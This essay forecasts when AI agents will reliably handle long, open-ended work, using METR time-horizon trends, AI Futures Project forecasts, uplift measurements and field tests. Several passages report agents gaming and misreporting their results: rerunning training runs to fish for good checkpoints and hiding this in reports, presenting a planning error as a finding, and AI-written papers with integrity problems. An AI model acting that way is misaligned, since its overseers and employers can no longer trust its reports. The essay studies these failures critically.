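Counted from December 2026, the dates run from July 2027 to early 2032. With the faster trend, requiring a work-year at 80% instead of a work-month at 50% adds 25 months. Switching to the slower trend adds 7 months to the first row and about 31 to the last. The choice of threshold can therefore move the date as much as the measured trend does. Better data can narrow the range of doubling times, but a company still has to decide how long a job an agent must handle before it counts as reliable.

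The other inputs matter less. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date is one doubling time later. If the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon, as a constant failure rate would imply, the extra wait for 80% success on the faster trend falls from 12 months to about six.

All of this concerns self-contained tasks that a program can mark. Nobody has measured a time horizon for open-ended work, or its trend. If that horizon were five hours and doubled every 7.2 months, half as fast as METR's, agents would reach a 50% time horizon of one work-month in 36 months instead of seven.

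### Which trend to extend

A 3.6-month doubling time means horizons grow tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, contrasts that pace with the period before 2024, when horizons grew roughly threefold a year. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) made up a sizable share of computing spending, because a company can expand a small budget item much faster than its whole budget. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

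Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) chose between trends more systematically. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

This is useful for checking whether progress has sped up. It is less useful for forecasting several years ahead, because curves that are nearly identical today can diverge later. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling would take only 11 days less than on a steady trend, too small a difference to detect in METR's data. Yet agents would reach a work-year at 80% in 22 months instead of 32. At 36 months, the formula would give an infinite horizon.

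### The AI Futures Project's changing threshold

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario AI 2027, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its first milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November the group focused instead on the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

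| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast | Eli Lifland's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first three rows give medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought the milestone had a 50% chance of having arrived. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April changes. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

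Suppose the formula starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes and counts 2,000 hours to a year. The lower threshold then brings the date forward by roughly six months, and the faster doubling by roughly 16 months. The threshold change is harder to justify, though. An impressive agent already has a longer measured horizon, so its performance is a reason to lower the threshold only if the agent was more useful than that horizon suggested.

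Even with both changes, a steady trend reaches one year at 80% in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's April median. The rest of the difference probably comes from his model's assumption that growth will accelerate.

By August the team doubted the threshold itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

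Their simplest uplift model has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a five-month doubling time for the gain (the uplift minus one), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The model therefore forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

The new threshold affects the date much less. Requiring an uplift of 32, the full model's median value, adds only about four months. The starting value now matters a great deal:

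| Uplift in August 2026 | Months until an uplift of 20 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

All three starting values have some support. METR's latest trial with software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks those figures are too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls an uplift of 4 very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that such answers were weak evidence, partly because it is hard for people to give calibrated estimates of their own speed.

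Output gives an indirect estimate of the uplift from AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used an economic model to work out what this implies for a researcher who also does other work. In the model's simplest form, the uplift is 8 raised to the power of the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. If coding took a third of the time, the uplift is 2, and if it took half, the uplift is 2.8. This assumes that merged code measures useful output, which is doubtful if AI makes it easy to write more code than anyone needs.

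Kokotajlo's case for the growth rate is stronger than his case for the starting value. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may exaggerate, but that would explain the growth only if they exaggerated much more at the end than at the start. His five-month doubling time is also longer than the surveys imply.

Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Their forecasts also remained very uncertain. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

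### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

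The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

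METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% guess, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

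Access to unreleased models still makes this better evidence than an estimate from public models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Scores from unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. A doubling is a sensible central estimate, but a factor of 1.3 also deserves real weight.

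#### From a doubled pace to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (roughly 2^0.8). Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

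They used several methods:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
- Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November gave February 2027.

The February date deserves the least weight. Very few of the model's futures matched METR's estimate, and a model that assigned the present such a low probability may be wrong in ways that discarding the futures that didn't match can't fix. The team looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusions.

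Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew an even more striking inference from METR's report. She works at METR, but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument has four steps:

1. Model capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
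2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that number, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.
4. Researchers may therefore already have an uplift of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

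The squaring in the second step has a large effect. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same range would give only about 3 to 5. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. The wait for an Automated Coder depends heavily on the uplift. In the August model, an uplift of 10 instead of 2 would cut the wait from 21 months to about five.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will automate AI research sooner, and moderately supports the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that. Forecasts of reliable agents over the next two years depend mostly on the first conclusion.

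The 3.6-month doubling time for horizons already reflects the past year's progress, so halving it because METR found that progress had doubled would count the same acceleration twice. In the opening example, this would move the forecast for a work-month at 80% from 19 months away to ten.

### Does uplift avoid the missing benchmark?

Uplift is attractive for forecasting open-ended work because it can be measured on people's actual jobs, which already include vague goals, colleagues and clashing deadlines. Nobody has to build a 40-hour task or write an answer key. Its weakness is that the person using the agent still makes many of the choices.

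Suppose an employee would need 40 hours for the lamp launch, including four to decide what to do and what to drop. If an agent did all the other work instantly, the launch would still take four hours, so the uplift couldn't exceed 10. To reach 20, the agent would have to help with the decisions too. Uplift could therefore rise steadily from 2 to nearly 10 without the agent getting any better at setting priorities, and then stall, but the three-number model assumes that uplift wouldn't stall.

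Faster work can also be worth little. METR (2026) distinguishes speed uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from value uplift, the difference in how much useful work people get done. If an agent cuts the time to make a promotional video from ten hours to one, the speed uplift is 10. But if the lamp company then makes ten videos that nobody watches, it gains almost nothing. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers reported a median value uplift of 1.4 to 2, though METR has doubts about even that estimate.

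Giving everyone the same task makes it possible to measure speed-up without relying on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had AI, the design also avoids the problem that many developers now refuse to work without it.

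This is a much cleaner comparison than a survey, but it measures one model against another, while the AI Futures model needs a measure of how much a model helps compared with no AI. A tester could compare each new model with the last and multiply the results, but the product would apply only to that kind of task. The task also has an obvious score, the running time, so participants didn't have to decide what was worth doing.

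More tasks would help. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a forum post, proposes a fixed set of tasks whose completion times without AI are already estimated, preferably ones that are easy to verify. With 50 tasks that take a person with AI about an hour each, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. Such a study would reintroduce most of the gaps in existing benchmarks, because the designer again chooses the tasks and decides what counts as finished.

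A builder could adapt the method to prioritisation by setting up two random groups, using the pairs of competing jobs described earlier, with agents doing the work in both. A person would choose which jobs to do in one group, and the agent would choose in the other. The difference in the value of the finished jobs would show how much the agent's choices add or subtract. An ordinary uplift study can't separate this effect from the effect of faster work.

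### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts have now come due, or nearly so, and the errors go in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra: 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by autumn |
| AI 2027: best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027: OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
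| Benjamin Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median only slightly in case progress had sped up. Weeks later, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

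That correction may have gone a little too far. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 75 hours by the end of December. The difference is well within METR's measurement error, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It would therefore be fairer to say the January forecast was too low than that the March one was wrong.

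By contrast, AI 2027 mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August the team put it at 70% to 90%.

The result for time horizons depended on the comparison curve. The curve in the scenario's original graph contained an error, and actual horizons had grown at only 0.66 times its pace. But they had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the model behind the scenario. Anyone who wants credit for a forecast should therefore publish the exact numbers along with the graph.

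Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected some of the slowest progress, as did the public. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to 18. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

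Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends as a result, and the fast one continued. His record covers a period of acceleration, so it doesn't show that forecasters should always extend the latest trend. If progress had slowed, a halfway forecast would have been too high.

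In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell short, reaching a little over two hours. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

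Most of these forecasts concern scores on verifiable tasks, where companies can train models on automatic feedback. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters who expect faster progress because of the mathematics results should be cautious about expecting the same in open-ended work.

### Extending a trend without a natural unit

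Lewis objects that equal steps on a capability scale need not be equal gains. This objection applies to the whole method, including METR's assessment. Suppose Anthropic's index rose by 10 points one year and 19 the next. Progress nearly doubled only if a point near the top represents as much improvement as one lower down. Another index could rank every model in the same order but show steady progress.

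Uplift has a natural unit, because a factor of 2 means the work takes half the time. But the factor depends on which tasks are measured, and it changes when people start doing different work.

The argument for extending trends anyway is that a forecast needs only a score that rises predictably and a known relation between the score and the outcome, even if the steps on the scale are unequal. Epoch AI tested the first requirement by predicting results it had held back. Todd's errors also show that some scales are better for forecasting than others. He had not fully appreciated that, on this kind of curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who expected a gain of the same number of percentage points each year were bound to be surprised.

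Lewis's objection applies most strongly to the second requirement. Nobody has seen an agent with a work-year horizon at 80%, so we can't tell from past results whether one would run a project well. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation, which was reasonable. For a job like the lamp launch, a trend in software tasks is better evidence of when agents will be able to do the individual parts than of when they will run the whole project.

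### Predicting long jobs from simpler skills

Another approach is to measure the simpler skills that a long job requires and use those to predict success on the whole job. The lamp launch needs at least five: finding which steps depend on others, estimating how long they take, noticing clashes, judging which job is worth more, and recovering from problems. If the launch succeeds only when all five go well, and failures are independent, the agent's chance of success is the product of its five success rates.

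Suppose each skill fails 40% of the time now, and the failure rates halve every year:

| Year | Success rate for each skill | Success rate for the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 60% | 8% |
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |

At an 8% success rate, a builder who ran the launch ten times would have a 43% chance of seeing no successes, and would have no trend to extrapolate. The builder can already measure the skills at that point. Testing each skill takes only a short task, so the builder can run hundreds of tasks per skill.

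The prediction should be checked against complete jobs, since skills that work separately can fail when combined. In HORIZON's robot tasks, success on combined tasks fell much faster than it would have if mistakes were independent. A builder could measure the five skills in several current agents, predict each agent's success on a few dozen full launches, and run those launches. If the agents consistently did worse than predicted, the list of skills would be incomplete, or the skills would be interfering with one another.

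The hardest skill to include is judging what a job is worth. Existing tests cover dependencies, time estimates and recovery reasonably well, but Hall and Myers' graders couldn't agree on which research questions were better. If the other four skills reached 95% while this one stayed at 50%, the launch would succeed only 41% of the time. The forecast would then depend mostly on how quickly agents improve at judging worth, and nobody has a reliable trend for that skill.

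## Comparing the forecast with real work

The last check on a forecast is to give agents real jobs and have the people who need the work judge it. If benchmark scores imply that an agent can run half of the lamp company's launches unaided, the company can give the agent a few launches and count how many it would have accepted from an employee. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on freelance projects, office work and research.

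### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan and a redesigned ring. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they are worth $144,000 in total, which is an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

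Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR had measured at 12 hours, also took the test and succeeded on 4.2% of the projects. On METR's curve, its success rate falls that low only for tasks that take a person about 2,700 hours, far longer than a $600 project would take. A forecast based on the time horizon would have been far too optimistic.

Part of the reason is that agents do no worse on the projects that take people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's scale may still be sound for software, but a software horizon is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

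The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in roughly eight months, so the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew about sevenfold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the best agent would succeed on half of the projects about seven months after the Fable 5 result, and on 90% after about 16 months. These dates are probably too early, because some of the growth came from a better setup. The newer agents had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

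Cost also matters to an employer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average project is worth. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under the limit, but somebody would still have to find the acceptable results.

A model can't yet replace the human judges. The researchers adjusted a model judge until it matched human verdicts on four earlier agents, then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still bad at that kind of computer work.

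### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each agent got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

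In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded AI agents' work against the requirements it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

An agent that scores 65% may still complete few tasks in full. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 90% per requirement it will do so about a third of the time, and at 99% about nine times in ten. Scores can therefore rise for a long time before employers can hand many tasks to agents, and then the number they can hand over may grow quickly.

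The agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A rerun could have fixed this planning mistake, but Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

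Newer models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) had judged to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's summary. Even so, the two results suggest that an agent can improve substantially on verifiable tasks and still fall short of an employee's standard.

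Agents clearly succeeded at one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. Agents will always fail a test that drops each task once they can do it, however many tasks they take over, so a forecaster should keep counting the removed tasks as successes.

### Research without an answer to copy

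Another Epoch AI test, InnovationEval, required agents to carry out a research project from the first idea to the final report. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a new way to improve an already trained language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for training models, and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither agent had seen. In this technique, called SDPO, a model learns from its own mistakes.

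On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method. But Sol's method slowed training, and for the same training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from Sol reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both agents also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many runs can look good even if the method is useless. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real gain. The agents' reasoning shows they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report didn't mention its reruns.

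Even agents that already had the idea couldn't fully carry it out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and both had apparently memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without crediting it, but didn't fully solve the task. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper. These attempts are close to the earlier suggestion of giving an agent a correct plan to find out whether it can carry it out.

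*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. The researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

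The two studies are probably consistent, because writing code that runs is only part of research. When an experiment gives a poor result, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is bad, the code has a bug or the test was too small. Fable 5.1 had a good method and dropped it too soon. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a research task without internet access. It found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

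METR (2026) also found direct evidence of poor prioritisation when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR has since used Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report, alongside a competition to train a small language model quickly, according to its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Testing every new model on both kinds of task would show whether the performance gap between them is closing.

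Across these studies, the agents were strongest at programming. They failed at choosing what to try, planning informative experiments and getting methods to work, and they often reported failures as successes. Misreporting appears elsewhere too. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity problems in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents. None of the 135 met all of the scientists' criteria. Misreporting is expensive for an employer, because somebody has to check the runs reported as successes as well as the failed ones.

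### A real shop

Simulated businesses can be compared with a real one. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

In the original Vending-Bench, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned $500 into $2,218 on average. A major difference was that the simulated customers bought according to a formula and didn't haggle, while Anthropic's staff talked the real agent into discounts and free goods. The real agent also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. Every model in Vending-Bench had broken down in at least one run, which was some warning of another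 problem. The real agent spent part of a day insisting that it was a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blazer.

Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second agent as its manager, and weeks that ended in a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and little to the manager. The agent could still be too eager to please, so its profits depended on how hard customers pushed. This suggests that a simulated shop should include customers who argue, although one shop with friendly, mischievous customers isn't enough to calibrate a simulator.

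### Why mathematics went differently

Over the same period, AI has done very well in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. This success with famous problems has to be reconciled with agents' failure to produce an acceptable chart.

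Task length explains little of the contrast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it so that a program can check every step. That would take a person a very long time. Length doesn't predict failure on the freelance projects either. Mantell and Stewart give another example, the strategy game Slay the Spire, which requires long stretches of play. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win about 85%.

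The choice of problem explains somewhat more. Mathematicians had already decided that these 100 problems mattered, so the AI systems didn't have to. But freelance clients also specify what they want, and Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the research questions. In those cases the agents failed at the smaller choices left to them, such as which evidence would settle a question.

The mathematics also looks better because laboratories can choose which results to announce. A laboratory can try all 100 problems and announce the ones it solves, while an employer needs the agent to do a particular job. Solving 32 of 100 famous problems is a historic achievement, even though an employee who finished only 32% of the assigned work would soon be fired.

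The most important difference is probably that a program can check whether a proof is correct. Such a program can provide feedback during training and pick out one success from many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Epoch AI's agents had one attempt at each task, and even if they had made 300 attempts at a chart, no program could reliably pick out the one that communicates best.

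InnovationEval is evidence that checkability isn't the whole explanation, since its agents could measure their progress and still failed. But each measurement was noisy and took a lot of computing, and agents seem to need checks that are accurate and take little computing. The two kinds of work were also done by different models with different budgets, so the comparison can't settle the question.

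A more direct test would keep the job the same and change only the checking. One group of agents would get a single attempt at each of Epoch AI's tasks. Another would get ten, with a staff member saying after each one whether it was acceptable. If the second group did much better than ten independent attempts would predict, the feedback was helping the agents improve their work. If it did only as well as ten independent attempts would predict, checking mainly helped by picking out good attempts.

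### How much weight field tests can bear

Real jobs are expensive to set up and grade, so most field tests are small. If an agent fails all 11 tasks in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate for similar tasks is 24%. If it fails on both of two research papers, the limit is 78%. The Remote Labor Index is much larger, so its estimate of 15.8% is more precise, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

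The judges can also introduce error. Someone who knows that an agent did the work may look harder for faults, and a researcher may undervalue a good answer that differs from the one they published. A builder should mix in work by people and hide from the judges who did each piece, as METR did with its software maintainers. If Epoch AI's employees scored 85% on its requirements under blind grading, an agent at 65% would be 20 points behind them, though 35 points short of a perfect score.

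The CRUX project, which ran the study by Kirgis and colleagues, also recorded its coauthors' predictions before the agents started, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). This makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was obvious. Testing a second scaffold was worthwhile too, because the choice of scaffold can change a model's score. On a set of ARC puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the scaffold kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old actions instead of dropping them.

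Outsiders can't easily check private tasks, but public ones soon end up in training data, as the SDPO paper did. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks private, let an outside group inspect them, and publish a few examples with the agents' full work.

Results also go out of date quickly. The best Remote Labor Index result here is from Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment, the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, so a six-month field test may describe agents that nobody uses any more. A builder can reduce the delay by preparing the tasks and training the judges in advance, then running the same tasks on each major model within a week of its release. Including one older model every time would show whether the judges' standards had changed.
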